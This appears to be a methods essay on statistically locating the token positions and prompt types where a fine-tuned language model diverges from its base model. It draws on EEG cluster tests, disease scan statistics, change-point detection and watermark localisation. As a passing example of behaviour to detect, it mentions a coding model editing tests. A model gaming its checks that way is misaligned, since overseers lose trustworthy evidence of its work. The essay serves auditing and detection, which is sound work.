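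If five of 20 groups have excesses so large that their p-values are practically zero, those five take the first five ranks. The smallest p-value among the other 15 groups, which have no excess, then passes if it is at most 6 × 0.05/20, or 0.015. If those 15 groups are independent, the probability that at least one of them passes is at least 20%. The expected share of false findings is still under 4%, so the procedure is working as intended. Rousselet simulated the same arrangement and found that the family-wise error rate among the 15 groups grew with the size of the real effects in the other five.

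The target for false discoveries also applies to the whole list of flagged regions, not to each part of it. Suppose the procedure flags 100 regions at the 5% level, and 95 are real changes in how the model lays out its answers. The other five could all be false, and they could be the only flagged regions that involve editing tests.

### Clusters in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have argued about this problem for years. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record brain activity from outside the head, often at hundreds of time points and dozens of sensors. Researchers often use a cluster-based permutation test to compare two experimental conditions. The test compares the conditions at every time point, keeps the points that pass an ordinary 5% threshold, joins adjacent ones into clusters and adds up the test statistics in each cluster. It then shuffles the condition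 labels of whole trials thousands of times and records the largest cluster sum from each shuffle. A cluster is significant if its sum exceeds 95% of these maxima.

Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in a paper on what these tests can say about when and where an effect occurs, argue that researchers infer more from a significant cluster than the test supports. The null hypothesis is that shuffling the labels does not change the distribution of the data. The test gives one p-value for each cluster and none for the individual time points in it. A researcher who reports that an effect began at 125 milliseconds because the cluster began then has not tested that claim.

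Rousselet describes the simulation behind their warning. It compared 50 trials of noise from one person's EEG recording with 50 trials that also contained a signal with a known onset. In each of 10,000 runs, the first significant time point served as the estimated onset. This estimate was too early in more than 20% of runs, and wrong by 40 milliseconds or more in over 10%. The most common estimate was still later than the true onset, because a signal is hardest to detect where it begins.

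Frossard and Renaud (2021) explain the early errors in *The Cluster Depth Tests*. A time point with no effect still passes the 5% threshold about one time in 20. If a point that passes is next to a real effect, it joins that effect's cluster and shares its p-value. An effect in time has two ends, so the probability of at least one false point is almost 10% if the ends are independent. A region on a map has more neighbours, and with 12 independent ones the probability would be 46%.

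Specialists disagree about how much a significant cluster supports. In *Cluster-based permutation tests on pre-defined time windows*, a mailing-list reply, Popov (2022) takes the strict view: "You confirm a significant effect, not a significant cluster." Frossard and Renaud accept the region claim, that the cluster contains at least one true effect. They assume that the noise in the unaffected stretches is the same whatever happens elsewhere. Maris (2018), who helped introduce the test for EEG and MEG, separates inference from interpretation in *Cluster based permutation test interpretation*. Maris says that the p-value applies only to rejecting the null hypothesis, but that researchers can still use a cluster's extent, along with earlier findings, to argue for where the effect lies. This is also good advice for evaluators, who can read the responses in the cluster for further evidence.

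*Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations*, a 2026 EEG study, treats its cluster tests as complementary evidence because they don't give a precise onset, duration or location.

Sassenhagen and Draschkow tested only one method, so Rousselet compared six on simulated data with a true onset at 160 milliseconds. The change-point method in the last row looks for shifts in the series of test statistics and assumes that an effect exists.

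| Method | Control of the family-wise rate | Median error | Mean absolute error | Onset too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster sum | Weak | 34 ms late | 34.0 ms | 0.3% |
| Cluster depth | Strong, under conditions | 40 ms late | 41.5 ms | 3.0% |
| Simulated maximum | Strong | 44 ms late | 45.8 ms | 1.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Weak | 22 ms late | 48.6 ms | 32.3% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Weak | 40 ms late | 42.5 ms | 5.4% |
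| Change point | None | 24 ms late | 24.8 ms | 5.6% |

A guarantee for each point evidently doesn't make the estimated boundary more accurate. The simulated maximum has strong control but a larger average error than the ordinary cluster test, because strict cutoffs miss the weak beginning of an effect. In Rousselet's simulation, the ordinary test estimated the onset too early far less often than in Sassenhagen and Draschkow's 2019 simulation. Rousselet used synthetic noise and a single electrode, whereas they used real noise and several electrodes. A cluster that spans electrodes can absorb more neighbouring points, which may explain part of the difference.

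Frossard and Renaud developed the cluster depth test in the table to address false points at the edges of clusters. It compares the first point of an observed cluster with the first points of clusters in shuffled data, the second with the second points, and so on. It then repeats this from the other end and keeps the larger p-value for each point. Rousselet needed only the onset, so he counted only from the start. The guarantee on the error rate requires noise that behaves the same way throughout the recording and at most one unbroken block of real effects in each cluster. In simulations with two effects one time point apart, the error rate sometimes exceeded 5% but never 10%.

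In EEG recordings from 15 people who saw images for either 16 or 166 milliseconds, the ordinary cluster at one electrode ran from 125 to 257 milliseconds after the image appeared. The depth test supported the claim that the difference began no later than 127 milliseconds and ended no earlier than 248, but it did not rule out gaps in between. Correcting for all 64 electrodes shrank the supported interval at this electrode to 161–165 milliseconds. When an evaluator adds more prompts or templates to a search, the supported region should shrink in a similar way.

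### How far disease clusters miss the true boundary

Epidemiologists can measure the accuracy of a cluster's boundary by planting an outbreak in simulated data. Tango and Takahashi (2005), in *A flexibly shaped spatial scan statistic for detecting clusters*, did this on a map of 113 wards, cities and villages in Tokyo and neighbouring Kanagawa. They simulated 1,000 maps for each of four planted clusters, with 200 expected cases across the map and three times the normal risk inside the cluster.

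The table compares two kinds of window, both with Kulldorff's score and a limit of 15 regions. The circular window contains a region and its nearest neighbours. The flexible window can contain any connected set of regions within the same neighbourhood. Each pair in the table gives the circular result first. The averages include maps without a significant cluster, which count as missing every region.

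| True cluster | Significant result | Exact boundary | Regions missed, on average | Regions wrongly included, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 regions, circular | 98.0% / 96.4% | 73.8% / 14.2% | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.72 / 2.95 |
| 4 regions, not circular | 97.2% / 97.9% | 0% / 12.7% | 0.74 / 0.10 | 2.53 / 2.55 |
| 4 other regions, not circular | 80.1% / 89.0% | 0% / 13.8% | 1.74 / 0.49 | 3.15 / 2.24 |
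| 5 regions, long and narrow | 57.6% / 67.3% | 0% / 24.2% | 2.77 / 1.77 | 1.71 / 1.09 |

A scan that usually detects an outbreak may still rarely find its exact boundary. For the first four-region cluster, both scans gave a significant result on about 97% of maps, but the circular scan never found the exact boundary and the flexible scan found it on only 13%. The circular scan couldn't find it because no circle on this map contains exactly those four regions. It reported a cluster of 12 or more regions on about a fifth of the maps.

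The flexible scan's errors are easier to work with. When it found a significant cluster, that cluster contained the whole true cluster in 91–100% of cases, depending on the true cluster's shape. It typically also included two or three normal regions, so an investigator could use it as the outer limit for a closer search. These figures are for a tripled risk and a background that follows the Poisson model exactly. Tango and Takahashi acknowledge that real disease risks vary from region to region, so the boundaries found in real data are probably less accurate.

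The search with the most freedom located the cluster least accurately. On one simulated map with a true cluster of four regions, the circular scan reported two of them and the flexible scan reported all four plus a neighbour. Tango and Takahashi also ran Duczmal and Assunção's method, which searches among connected regions without keeping them close to a centre. It reported 15 regions when the maximum cluster size was 15, and 20 when the maximum was 20. All these clusters had a p-value of 0.001.

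The oversized clusters scored higher than the true one. The circular scan's cluster scored 20.1, the flexible scan's 29.7, and the two oversized clusters 31.8 and 36.0. The true cluster scores only 27.3, calculated from the counts that Tango and Takahashi list, so a better search for the highest score would not have found it. By chance, some normal regions always have slightly more cases than expected, and a search that can choose any connected shape joins them. The extra regions also lower the estimated risk inside the cluster, from 3.4 times normal for the flexible scan to 2.3 times normal for the 20-region cluster. Tango and Takahashi suggest a penalty for complicated shapes. They show this comparison for a single map, but write that the less restricted method produced oversized clusters in most of their trials.

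For groups of prompts, this argues for a simple rule about which groups can form a region, set before the scan.

### When tests overlap or share noise

The tests in a scan are rarely independent, because overlapping regions share data and neighbouring points often share noise. Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid under any dependence, but they lose power when tests are correlated because they still count ten near-copies of one test as ten. Frossard and Renaud call this loss "disastrous" for large numbers of correlated tests.

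The simulated maximum accounts for dependence only if the simulated data have the same dependence as the real data. Shuffling whole trials preserves this dependence because it keeps each trial's time points together. Simulating every point independently makes the cutoff too strict for tests of single points, because independent points produce a higher maximum than positively correlated ones. For regions that pool many points, it can make the cutoff much too lenient. If every pair of tokens in a run of 25 has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their total is 25 × (1 + 24 × 0.1), or 85 times the variance of one token. With independent tokens it would be only 25 times, so the simulation would understate the standard deviation by a factor of 1.84, and ordinary runs of tokens would look like clusters.

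Benjamini–Hochberg has a proven guarantee for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Davis and Walther (2026) point out in *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection* that tests on overlapping intervals may not meet either condition. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but it divides the significance thresholds by an extra factor, which grows from 2.93 for ten tests to about 7.5 for 1,000. Correlated noise can also make false findings occur in runs. This may be why the onsets estimated with Benjamini–Hochberg in Rousselet's simulation had 23 times the variance of those from the cluster test. The procedure behaved quite differently with uncorrelated noise.

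### Intervals that contain a change

Rousselet makes a more basic objection to all the methods that test each point or cluster for an effect. A boundary separates a side with no excess from a side with an excess. Taking the first significant point as the boundary assumes that the earlier, non-significant points have no effect, without testing the difference between the two sides.

Change-point methods do test where the difference lies. A change point is a position in a sequence where the distribution of the data shifts. Davis and Walther split a stretch of the sequence at a candidate position and compare the two parts. They repeat this test over stretches of many lengths and positions. If the two parts differ by more than chance would likely produce, the stretch probably contains a change. Because each test uses only the data in its stretch, a change elsewhere can't cause the finding.

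These stretches overlap, so Davis and Walther use a recent variant of Benjamini–Hochberg called IndBH. It takes every set of non-overlapping stretches, applies Benjamini–Hochberg to each set while still counting all the tests, and reports every stretch that passes in at least one set. In the example with ten p-values, it would report four findings if no stretches overlapped and one if they all did. If the only overlap were between the stretches with p-values of 0.012 and 0.019, it would report three.

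The result is a list of intervals, and the expected share of them that contain no change is at most the chosen level. Among 100 non-overlapping intervals at the 5% level, an evaluator should expect no more than five to contain no change. Davis and Walther prove that this guarantee still holds if the analyst keeps only the intervals that contain no other reported interval, or only the largest non-overlapping set. Other ways of dropping findings can raise the share of false ones above the target, so an evaluator who removes flagged passages by hand may lose the guarantee.

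*Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter guarantee. Its method, COMBI-SCAN, compares the sum of the observations just before a position with the sum of equally many just after it. It starts with narrow windows, moves to wider ones, and reports a window when the difference passes a threshold. Later windows can't overlap those already reported. To set the threshold, the method simulates the largest difference in artificial data with the estimated covariance of the real noise. For long sequences, the probability that every reported window contains a true change is at least about 95%. However, the paper's simulations test only a companion method for monitoring incoming data, so they don't show how long a sequence has to be for this guarantee to hold.

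Both guarantees support the region claim, applied to a change instead of an excess. Neither means that every position in the interval differs.

### Doubtful assumptions for text

Independence is the most doubtful assumption for tokens, because each next-token distribution depends on all the text before it. Davis and Walther state that their guarantees fail without independence. Bastian and colleagues extend the theory behind one version of their scan to noise whose dependence fades with distance, but the user must then estimate how the noise is correlated over long stretches. Dependence may not fade in a response whose early tokens commit the model to refusing or to answering in French.

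The methods also assume that, when nothing has changed, both sides of a position have the same kind of noise. Divergence probably varies more where many continuations are plausible than in the middle of a long word. Davis and Walther note that unequal variance violates their null hypothesis, so a shift from prose to a fixed formula could look like a change even if fine-tuning had no special effect there.

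A third assumption is that the average level stays constant between changes. *Sparse but Critical* found sparse changes after reinforcement learning, which suggests isolated spikes rather than long plateaus. A spike at a single token is two changes one position apart, and COMBI-SCAN is only guaranteed to detect changes that are large enough and far enough apart. Testing individual tokens may therefore suit such data better.

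Extreme values are easier to handle. Bastian and colleagues assume that very large deviations are rare, which may not hold for KL divergence. JS divergence meets this condition because it is bounded. When Davis and Walther simulated noise so extreme that its variance was infinite, two competing methods, SMUCE and FDRSeg, had error rates above 50% with a target of 10%. Davis and Walther's own method stayed within the target by using a test that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

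Responses are much more plausibly independent than tokens, as long as the evaluator samples each response separately. This makes the pointwise claim about the eight groups of prompts fairly easy to check. The evaluator can sample new responses in each group, compute one p-value per group from whole responses, and apply the Holm correction to the eight p-values. As with the tax prompts, the correction doesn't have to cover the original 40 groups because the responses are new.

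## Can a scan find the token positions where the models differ?

A window scan works best when divergence is clustered, so its performance depends on how fine-tuning spreads divergence over a response. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 responses from each trained version to every problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and computed the JS divergence from the base model at each position.

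Divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO. DAPO allows larger increases in a token's probability at each training step and has no penalty for moving away from the reference, which probably explains why it changed more positions. The team also trained two copies of a smaller model with DAPO, varying only the limit on those increases. The stricter limit changed fewer positions, but the most affected positions had higher divergence. The team found similar sparsity in Qwen3-8B, in Mistral-Small-24B and on a set of science questions.

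On average, divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose modestly at the end. The team links the early peak to choices about how to approach a problem. Individual responses varied a lot, with high divergence appearing sporadically throughout.

A scan of individual positions should use the models' full distributions, because truncating them can hide a change or create one. The team sampled with a "top-p" of 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of 0.7, and they usually made the same cut before computing divergence. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.72 and the reference gives it 0.99, the cut reduces both distributions to that one token and the JS divergence is zero. With the full distributions and only two candidate tokens, it is about 0.09. If the policy instead gives the first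 of two tokens 0.71 and the reference gives it 0.69, the cut removes the second token only from the policy's distribution, and the JS divergence is about 0.12 instead of 0.0002. The team found the same overall sparsity with estimates of the full distributions, so the main result stands.

### Sparsity depends on the training method

The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 42,000 worked examples from another model. This changed far more positions than DAPO did and raised divergence across the whole response, though still most near the start. The training text may explain part of the difference, since a model learns from its own responses in reinforcement learning but here had to learn another model's way of writing.

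Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee sparse changes either. In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on self-distilled training, which uses the same model as student and teacher. The student is given only the problem, while the teacher is also given a correct solution. In correct responses, an existing method, RLSD, gives extra credit to tokens that the teacher favours, whereas their own method, RLRT, gives it to tokens that the teacher would not have predicted.

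Kim and colleagues took 30 problems that the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts, and counted the positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. The models trained with RLSD and with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, stayed close to the base model at most positions, while the model trained with RLRT diverged at far more of them. At the high-divergence positions, the RLRT model kept only about half of the base model's 20 most probable tokens, compared with about 80% for the other two. So an evaluator who knows only that a model went through reinforcement learning can't assume that its changes are sparse.

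### The null hypothesis when the probabilities are known

Suppose the JS divergence at position 212 of a response is 0.03. An evaluator who has both models' full distributions can calculate this number exactly, apart from small numerical errors, and will get it again by rerunning the models on the same text. The models therefore certainly differ at position 212. The evaluator doesn't have to ask whether the difference arose by chance, as an epidemiologist does when 25 cases appear where 10 were expected, since a district with ordinary risk could have produced them.

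Chance affects the results because the evaluator sees only a sample of the policy's possible responses, and because divergence varies between positions for reasons unrelated to the change under investigation. A useful null hypothesis is therefore that divergence at a position is no higher than expected from a baseline for similar positions. The choice of baseline determines what counts as a finding.

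Relative position belongs in the baseline, or else a scan will keep rediscovering that responses diverge at the start. So does the entropy of the reference's distribution, which measures how undecided the reference is:

$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and log 2, or 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. In *Sparse but Critical*, the positions that training left alone mostly had low entropy. SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where the base model was undecided, while DAPO also overrode some confident predictions. A baseline that ignored entropy would tend to flag passages of open-ended reasoning and pass over arithmetic. With entropy included, a change to a confident prediction stands out more, because the baseline expects few changes there.

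The entropy should come from the reference, not the policy. Fine-tuning changes the policy's entropy, so adjusting for it could hide part of the change the evaluator is looking for, much as adjusting for a suspected cause can hide a disease cluster.

It is less clear whether the baseline should also include the token itself. The Qwen team found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet most occurrences of "the" had low divergence, so context evidently matters more than the word. But *Imprinting* (2026), a study of training a student model on a teacher's responses, labelled about 2% of tokens as divergent and found clear patterns by word. Of the words that appeared at least 50 times in both teachers' responses, 941 had significantly different divergence rates between the two teachers. For the teacher that avoided harm, divergence was concentrated on function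 words such as articles and prepositions. Including the word in the baseline would remove such patterns from the results, which helps if they are only a matter of style but could hide the main finding if they are not.

### Whose responses to score

Both models have to read the same text, and responses from the policy are the natural starting point because they contain whatever the policy has learned to do and make the sum of the KL values meaningful. The Qwen team used them, as did Kim and colleagues.

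They can mislead about how long a change lasts, however. Suppose a coding model starts to edit a test. The reference would rarely have produced the token that opens the edit, so divergence is high there. After that token, the reference may continue the edit much as the policy does, because language models are good at continuing whatever text they are given. The map then has one spike where the edit starts and little divergence over the rest of it. An investigator who finds an isolated spike should therefore read the text that follows, since the behavior of interest may continue there.

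Using a fixed set of responses from the reference instead lets the evaluator score the suspect model and several harmless fine-tuned models on the same tokens. The expected divergence at each position is then the average over the harmless models, so the evaluator doesn't need to group positions by entropy. But these responses may not include what only the policy would write. It makes sense to produce both maps but test them separately, because the same baseline won't suit both. Text from the policy can differ from what the reference would usually generate and raise the reference's entropy. The Qwen team suggests this may have affected their results for imitation training.

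### Building the scan

After choosing the text and recording both models' distributions, the evaluator can turn divergence into a count by calling a position "high" if its JS divergence is above 0.1, the level both studies used. The two-token example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 is just above 0.1. Counting high positions solves the problem that divergence has no natural unit, but it treats 0.11 and 0.69 alike. The evaluator could instead keep the values and score windows with a normal distribution, but that distribution fits poorly when 83% or 98% of the values are near zero. The evaluator should fix the threshold in advance, since trying several and keeping the best adds a search over thresholds.

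*Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) follows this approach for measurements from an industrial process. It marks the measurements above a threshold, counts the marks in every window of a fixed length, and lists the windows with the highest counts. The p-values are conditional on the total number of marks, so they measure only how unusual the marks' positions are, which is what we need to locate a change. But the calculation assumes that every arrangement of the marks is equally likely if nothing is wrong, and that isn't true of tokens, because high values are more common near the start.

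The evaluator therefore needs an expected rate for each position. Suppose a separate set of responses from a harmless fine-tuned model has 5,000 positions that are in the middle fifth of the response and have reference entropy between 0.5 and 1. If 100 of them are high, the expected rate for such positions is 2%. A window's expected count B is the sum of the rates for its positions. If its observed count is C, its score is C log(C/B) + B − C, the expectation-based score from the outbreak scan.

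When a position's expected rate is near zero, its score depends heavily on the exact rate. A single high value scores 10.5 if the expected rate is 0.00001 but 5.9 if it is 0.001, and few evaluators will have enough harmless data to distinguish these rates. It is safer to merge positions into groups that each contain a reasonable number of high values.

The baseline could instead come from the policy's other responses. The scan would then test whether a passage is unusual for this policy, rather than whether it changed more than it would under harmless fine-tuning. It would miss a change that appears at the same stage of every response, because that change would raise the baseline there.

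### Shuffling whole responses

We can estimate how high the best window would score by chance if we shuffle whole responses, as analyses of brain recordings do with whole trials. Keeping each response intact preserves the dependence between its tokens.

Suppose the evaluator has 100 responses from the suspect model and 1,900 from a harmless one, to the same mix of prompts. The evaluator used none of them to set the baseline, because responses that helped set the expected rates would fit those rates too well. The computer scans the suspect's 100 responses and records the highest score. It then draws 100 responses at random from all 2,000, records their highest score, and repeats this 999 times. The p-value comes from the same rank formula as in an outbreak scan.

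In this design, one extreme response can't produce a p-value much below 0.05, because a random draw of 100 from 2,000 includes that response 5% of the time. Adding harmless responses would lower this limit. Another option is to pool the suspect's responses by cutting each into 50 equal slices and adding up the counts for each slice across responses. A region is then a run of slices, and even a moderate excess at the same stage of many responses can be significant. Pooling doesn't help if the change comes early in some responses and late in others.

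A more serious limitation is that shuffling compares the suspect with only one harmless model. Two harmless training runs also produce slightly different models, and with enough responses the test would distinguish those too. To show that the suspect stands out from harmless fine-tuning in general, the evaluator still needs several harmless models.

### An example with 400 tokens

For example, a scan might cover a single response of 400 tokens, chosen before anyone looked at its divergence, with an expected rate of 2% at every position. If the scan considers every window from 1 to 50 tokens long, there are 400 windows of one token, 399 of two and so on down to 351 of fifty, which makes 18,775 in all.

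The highest-scoring window is 50 tokens long. It contains eight high positions, compared with an expected count of one, and they are spread evenly from its first token to its last. Its score is 8 log 8 + 1 − 8, or 9.6. If this were the only window tested, the result would be very strong evidence of a cluster, because a Poisson count with a mean of 1 is eight or more with a probability of about 0.00001.

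The Bonferroni correction for 18,775 windows requires a p-value of at most 0.05/18,775, or about 0.0000027. The window's p-value is almost four times that, though a ninth high position would have brought it below the threshold. The Poisson distribution is only an approximation, since 50 tokens can't contain more than 50 high positions. The exact probability for independent tokens is about 0.0000065, which is also above the threshold.

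The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because the windows overlap heavily. Two 50-token windows that start one token apart share 49 tokens. If the 18,775 windows behave like fewer than about 5,000 independent tests, a window with a p-value of 0.00001 is significant at the 5% level.

The evaluator can estimate that number by scanning 999 whole responses of similar length from a harmless model and recording the highest score in each. If 20 of these scores exceed 9.6, the p-value is 21/1000, or 0.021, and the window is significant. As in an outbreak scan, using the highest score from each response accounts for the overlap between windows.

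Comparing against the 999 responses also accounts for bursts, which can weaken the finding. If high positions tend to come in groups in harmless responses too, perhaps because one change of approach affects several tokens in a row, many more of the 999 responses will exceed 9.6. If 100 did, the p-value would be 0.101. Neither Bonferroni nor the Poisson calculation would have accounted for this.

### Locating watermarked passages

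No study has tested this scan on two language models. The closest task that has been tested is finding the watermarked passages in a partly watermarked text. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and the watermark slightly raises the probability of green ones. Ordinary text contains a known share of green tokens, so a passage with a much higher share is probably watermarked.

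*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) includes WinMax, a method very similar to an outbreak scan. It tries every continuous span of tokens and keeps the one whose green count is the most standard deviations above expectation. Because the search tests many spans, the cutoff comes from running the same search on text without a watermark. WinMax did about as well as a single test of the whole text in most settings and much better at an attack level of 90%, when little of the watermark was left. A test based on the lengths of unbroken green runs did no better than the whole-text test at any setting. These results measure how well each method detects that a text contains a watermark, not how accurately the best span matches the marked passage.

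A scan's score depends heavily on the length of its window. *WaterSeeker* (2024) derives the expected score of a window of length W when the watermarked passage has length L. If the window lies inside the passage, the score grows with the square root of W. If the window contains the passage and extends beyond it, the score is proportional to L divided by the square root of W, so it falls as the window gets longer. The best window is exactly as long as the passage, and one that is four times too long or too short gets only half the best score. For divergence, this favors trying many window lengths, even though doing so requires a stricter cutoff.

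Li, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, looked for the boundaries instead. They slid a 20-token window along 500-token texts and computed a p-value for each position by comparing the real key with randomly drawn keys. They then searched the p-values for change points. Neighbouring windows share tokens, so their p-values are dependent. The usual resampling methods don't account for this, so Li and colleagues resampled blocks of 20 neighbouring p-values.

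They also tested the method on texts that were watermarked throughout and so had no boundaries. The method still reported boundaries, particularly with two of the four watermarking schemes. In one such text, it placed a boundary at token 157 with one scheme and at token 158 with another. These errors occurred because the watermark was weak in some stretches, which looked like ordinary text. A scan of divergence could similarly split one long change into pieces wherever the models' predictions happen to be similar. The method also did worse on texts with four boundaries than on texts with one or two, at all but the most lenient threshold.

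*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* argues against treating the two ends of a passage as unrelated change points. Its method, WISER, looks for "epidemic" intervals, in which a series leaves its baseline and later returns to it. A cluster of divergence also fits this description.

### Judging each token separately

Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared WISER with two other methods in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, using text in which editing had broken up the watermark. They generated 400-token continuations of 1,000 documents with OPT-1.3B, a small language model, and edited the continuations in various ways. Their own method, SPOT, ignores token order. It gives each token a p-value and chooses a cutoff by estimating how many of the tokens that pass are unmarked. For example, if 1% of unmarked tokens pass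 a cutoff, about four should pass in an unmarked text of 400 tokens. If 20 pass in another 400-token text, about a fifth of them are probably unmarked.

The table gives the share of marked tokens that each method found while flagging at most 5% of the unmarked ones. The random edits replaced 10–40% of the tokens. The adversarial edits targeted tokens that carried strong evidence of the watermark. Lowering the temperature, a sampling setting, makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often.

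| Edits | Temperature | AOL | WISER | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 2.8% | 19.8% | 43.2% |
| Random | 0.7 | 4.2% | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Random | 0.5 | 4.4% | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 8.5% | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.7 | 8.6% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 7.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

These figures are low, given that flagging 5% of tokens at random would find 5% of the marked ones. They are also somewhat inflated, because Blanchet and colleagues report each method with the best settings from a search. Even SPOT's best result would be hard to use if marked tokens were rare. In a text of 1,000 tokens with 50 marked, finding 43% of the marked tokens while flagging 5% of the others would give about 22 correct flags and 48 false ones.

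Blanchet and colleagues also prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable for rules that judge each token by its own evidence, in long texts where marked tokens become rare. In some conditions, a test can reliably detect that a text contains marked tokens by adding up weak evidence from the whole text, but no rule of this kind can reliably identify even one of them. In every condition that they consider, any such rule that finds nearly all the marked tokens also makes many false findings. The proof doesn't cover methods that combine evidence from neighbouring tokens.

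### Locating machine-written passages

A related task is to find where a document switches between human and machine writing without relying on a watermark. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, scored each sentence by how likely it was to be machine-written and searched the scores for change points. One version of the method gives short sentences less weight because their scores are noisier. This weighting is relevant to divergence between models, where some passages also contain much less information than others.

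They tested the method on three sets of 100 documents, each with one boundary at a random place. They measured error mainly by sliding a window along each document and recording how often a method reported the wrong number of boundaries inside it. The weighted method's error was 0.19 on question-answering texts, 0.10 on news and 0.28 on stories. TextTiling, which looks for changes of subject, found no boundaries in any document, and its errors were 0.29, 0.31 and 0.31, in the same order. The weighted method is therefore clearly useful for news but hardly better than reporting no boundaries for stories, where it found 2.6 too many on average.

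Classifying each sentence separately was much worse for stories, with an error of 0.91 and about 12 extra boundaries. This is good evidence for combining neighbouring sentences when authorship comes in long blocks. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an estimated boundary can be from the true one, and extend it to scores whose dependence fades with distance. The bound grows with the square of a measure of that dependence, so a boundary can be very uncertain when the scores are strongly dependent.

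### What does not carry over to divergence

The watermark methods have a ready-made baseline, which divergence lacks. Anyone with the key can draw new random keys to simulate as much unmarked text as needed. The baseline for divergence is built from harmless models, and an error in it affects every p-value.

The researchers also knew the right answers, because they had inserted the passages or made the edits themselves. A similar test for divergence would fine-tune a model to behave differently in a known part of its responses, then check whether the scan finds that part. The right answer would still be less clear than with a watermark, which either survives at a token or doesn't, because an intended change to one passage may also alter the tokens that lead up to it.

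Comparing two models is easier than detecting a watermark in one respect, because an evaluator with both models can compute the exact divergence at every position. A watermark detector has only the sampled tokens, so it needs many of them to overcome the noise. Confident predictions also weaken a watermark, because the key has little influence when one token is almost certain, which is why the results in the table get worse at lower temperatures. When comparing models, however, a confident prediction that fine-tuning has overturned is among the easiest changes to detect.

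### When the high positions are isolated

A window scan has two disadvantages with isolated changes like those in *Sparse but Critical*, where swapping a small share of tokens at high-divergence positions was enough to undo the gains in accuracy. A 25-token window around one changed token mostly adds noise, and a one-token window has to pass a stricter cutoff because the scan also tests thousands of other windows. In the 400-token example, the Bonferroni cutoff is a p-value of 0.0000027 for windows and 0.000125 for single tokens, which is about 47 times less strict.

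To test single tokens, the evaluator can rank each position's divergence among harmless positions with similar entropy and relative position. If none of 9,999 harmless positions has a divergence as high, the p-value is 0.0001, which passes the cutoff for one response. Unlike the count of high positions, this method also uses the size of the divergence. But testing 100 such responses together would require about 800,000 harmless positions in each group of similar positions.

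Weaker changes that are scattered over the response need a different test. Suppose the response has 20 evenly spaced high positions where the baseline predicts eight. Each 50-token window then contains two or three high positions where one is expected, and a window containing three has a score of only 1.3. But if the positions are independent, the baseline probability of 20 or more high positions in the whole response is about 0.00025. A simple count therefore detects the change easily, although the data don't show which 12 or so of the 20 are the extra ones. Blanchet and colleagues describe this situation, in which a change can be detected but not located.

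An evaluator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run the window scan and the single-token test at 2.5% each, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. If the evaluator can run only one test, the window scan is the better choice after imitation training, which raises divergence over long stretches. The single-token test probably has the better chance of finding a difference after reinforcement learning with a method like SimpleRL.

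## Can a scan find the types of prompt on which the models differ?

A scan of a response can use the fixed order of the tokens, but to scan prompts the evaluator first has to divide them into groups, and any way of dividing them can hide some changes.

### Drawing the map

The simplest map uses ready-made categories. Pope and colleagues used categories from Anthropic's Persona dataset, each with 1,000 statements about one trait or belief, such as agreeableness or an interest in science. These categories are easy to interpret, but they dilute a change that affects only a few prompts in each. If fine-tuning changed only the responses to requests that mention a deadline, and 2% of the prompts in every category mention one, every category will show the same small average change and none will stand out.

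Embeddings, the lists of numbers that reflect each prompt's meaning, give distances between prompts as well as borders. An evaluator can take each prompt as a centre and add its nearest neighbours one by one, as circular disease scans do with districts. With 1,000 prompts and regions of up to 100 prompts, this gives 100,000 regions. But embeddings reflect some features of a text more than others. Pope and colleagues instructed their embedding model to identify each text's topic or theme, so their clusters group texts by topic, and the requests with deadlines would again be scattered.

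Another option is to describe every prompt by several attributes, such as task, language and length, and treat combinations of them as regions. This can find a change confined to long legal requests in French, but only if someone recorded all three attributes.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses the difference between two models to help form the groups. Its embeddings represent words in context and also reflect how well each model predicts them, and it searches these for groups of words on which one model does better. It found groups that few people would have listed in advance, such as "were" in the phrase "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. However, the groups and the differences come from the same data, so a difference within such a group results partly from how the group was formed.

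### Blinded tests of each group

Pope and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on comparing two language models one type of prompt at a time, although they don't use a scan. They split each group of prompts into two sets and collect responses from both models. GPT-5 then reads about 20 responses from each model to prompts in the first set and writes a short description of how the two models differ. They instruct it to focus on differences in content more than in style or formatting.

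A second language model, Qwen3-Next, then receives this description and a single response to a prompt from the second set, but not the name of the model that wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the first model. The AUC summarises these ratings as the probability that a random response from the first model gets a higher rating than a random response from the second. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of ratings, gives a p-value for each group. A group's difference counts as validated if it passes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 0.05.

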